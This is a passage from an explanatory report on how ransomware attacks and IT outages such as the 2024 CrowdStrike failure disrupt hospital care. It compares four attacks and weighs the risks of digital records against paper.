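The study found no difference in deaths, but it counted only those in emergency departments. These averaged 0.3 a day at each trust, and the confidence interval was wide enough to allow a rise of about a third at infected trusts. A large increase in deaths there is unlikely, but the study can't show whether more patients died on the wards.

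A much larger outage began by accident on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used an existing system for detecting ransomware attacks, which checked every few hours whether hospitals' internet services responded. The system covered 2,232 American hospitals that used Epic's record software.

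Services failed at 759 of these hospitals, or 34 per cent. In one of the two types of check, the number of outages rose from an average of six a day to 128, so ordinary faults can explain only a small part of the total. The researchers found 1,098 affected services. Of these, 239 involved patients directly, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies, but more than half were either irrelevant to care or impossible to identify.

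About 58 per cent of the disruptions in the other type of check ended within six hours, and 8 per cent lasted more than two days. Tully and colleagues measured only whether services responded, so their study doesn't show how many patients, if any, were harmed. An internal system may also have kept working when its outside connection failed.

The faulty update disrupted more than four times as many American hospitals in one day as appear in the Medicare researchers' database of six years of ransomware attacks. It left the records intact, though, and the cause was known within hours. Staff had to repair each computer by hand, but they didn't have to search for an intruder or wonder whether the data were safe to use.

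### Four attacks compared

| Attack | What failed | Time to recover | Known effects on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's health service, 2021 | Computer systems across the country | About four months for nearly all systems | Cancelled appointments and interrupted cancer treatment |
| Change Healthcare, US, 2024 | A supplier that processes insurance claims and prescriptions | Weeks for the main services, longer for others | Delayed approvals for treatment and trouble obtaining medicines |
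| Synnovis, London, 2024 | A laboratory company serving several hospitals | Months | 170 reported cases of harm and one death linked to the attack |
| University of New Mexico, 2026 | One health system | Two days | Diverted ambulances and cancelled appointments |

The attack on Ireland's health service disabled all of its clinical and non-clinical systems, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. The attackers handed over a decryption key within a week, but PwC's later review shows that restoring nearly all the systems took until September. The key unlocked the data, but staff still had to clean and rebuild the systems. One study in the review by Straw and colleagues describes five Irish cancer patients whose radiotherapy was interrupted, which gave their tumours a chance to regrow.

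Many American hospitals and pharmacies relied on the payment processor Change Healthcare to find out whether an insurer would pay. In a March 2024 American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74 per cent reported a direct effect on patient care from its outage. The association was asking for government help at the time, and "direct effect" covers anything from a short delay to a missed treatment. Even so, the case shows that a hospital can keep all its own records and still be unable to provide some care.

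A cyberattack disabled the systems of Synnovis, which analysed blood for major London hospitals. The hospitals then had trouble matching blood to patients, so they postponed operations and asked donors for type O blood, which doctors can give to most people without matching it first. In 2025, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

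Investigators can't always confirm that a cyberattack caused a patient's death. In 2020, news outlets reported that a woman in Germany had died because an attack had forced her ambulance to go to a more distant hospital. She was already so ill that prosecutors later found too little evidence that the delay had caused her death.

The University of New Mexico's health system, which has the state's only top-level trauma centre, discovered a cyberattack on Monday 26 October 2026. It diverted ambulances for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgery for the day (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*). It cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). By Wednesday, all its facilities were working again, and it had paid no ransom (Greig,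 2026, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*).

None of these four attacks is known to have involved AI. The first three happened before the surge in software flaws found by AI, and the Change Healthcare attackers got in with stolen login details. The New Mexico attack came after the surge, but nobody has publicly linked it to a flaw that AI found. The cases still show how an outage affects patients, however the attackers got in.

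### Do digital records make attacks worse?

Ransomware can lock a hospital's records only if they are digital. As hospitals have replaced paper, they have also connected equipment that has little to do with records. Staff have reported that door locks, call buttons, blood fridges and pneumatic tubes failed during attacks. At a French hospital, surgeons had to cancel operations because staff could no longer check digitally whether instruments were sterile.

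Staff also lose the habit of working without computers. Straw and colleagues cite a study in which junior doctors who had trained entirely on digital systems struggled with paper. Younger nurses on Reddit felt that older colleagues coped better. If this is typical, outages will become harder to manage as experienced staff retire, unless hospitals train their replacements to work on paper.

But paper has dangers of its own, and patients face them every day. David Bates and colleagues reported in 1998 that serious medication errors at a Boston hospital fell from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days after doctors began ordering drugs by computer. (One patient in hospital for one day is one patient-day.)

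By a rough calculation from the Boston rates, a hospital with 400 patients (146,000 patient-days a year) would have about 1,560 serious medication errors a year on paper and 710 with computers. If it lost its computers for three weeks, it would still have fewer errors over the year than a hospital that used only paper, unless the error rate during the outage reached about ten times the paper rate.

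This comparison understates the harm of an outage because it counts medication errors but not delayed scans and treatment. But it also overstates how often outages happen, because most hospitals don't lose their records for three weeks every year. McGlave and colleagues estimate that only about 4 per cent of American hospitals suffered a ransomware attack in the six years they studied. The Boston study is old and covers one hospital, but the benefit it found would have to be far smaller for rare outages to cancel it out.

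Digital records are also easier to copy than paper ones. Hurricane Katrina destroyed many paper files in New Orleans in 2005, but doctors elsewhere could still open the digital records of military veterans who had fled the city. Copies protect against an attacker only if at least one is offline.

A hospital's dependence on digital systems makes a successful attack worse, but going back to paper would probably harm more patients than it saved. It makes more sense to keep the records digital and make sure doors, call buttons and emergency drug orders work without the network.

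### What decides how much harm an outage does?

The length of a disruption matters because patients can safely wait for some care, but not for long. A routine appointment can usually move from Monday to Thursday, but a month without chemotherapy can change a patient's outcome. The New Mexico hospitals recovered in two days. At AnMed, a health system in South Carolina, ten facilities were still closed 15 days after an attack in the summer of 2026, according to a report cited by Think Global Health. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* gives an average disruption of more than 24 days for attacks that force hospitals to switch to paper.

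How well a hospital has prepared to work without its digital records probably matters too, but researchers have hardly measured it. The Medicare study doesn't record which hospitals had a recent offline copy or had practised on paper, so it can't show how many deaths better preparation would have prevented. The Synnovis attack also showed that a hospital's own preparations aren't always enough. Paper forms can't replace a laboratory's blood tests, so a hospital that relies on one outside laboratory needs an arrangement with another.

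The number of hospitals hit at once could make the largest difference. If one of ten equal-sized hospitals in a city stops accepting ambulances, the other nine must each take about 11 per cent more ambulance patients. If five do, the remaining five must each take twice as many as usual. In San Diego, the attacked group had only a quarter of the county's hospital capacity, but waiting times still rose by almost half at the two departments studied.

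Nearly all the evidence on deaths comes from attacks that left most of a region's hospitals working. The estimate of 13 extra deaths per 1,000 could therefore be much too low for an attack that used a flaw in shared software to disable several neighbouring hospitals for weeks. In the CrowdStrike failure, a single fault reached hundreds of hospitals in a day, but no attacker has yet combined that reach with the lasting damage of ransomware.
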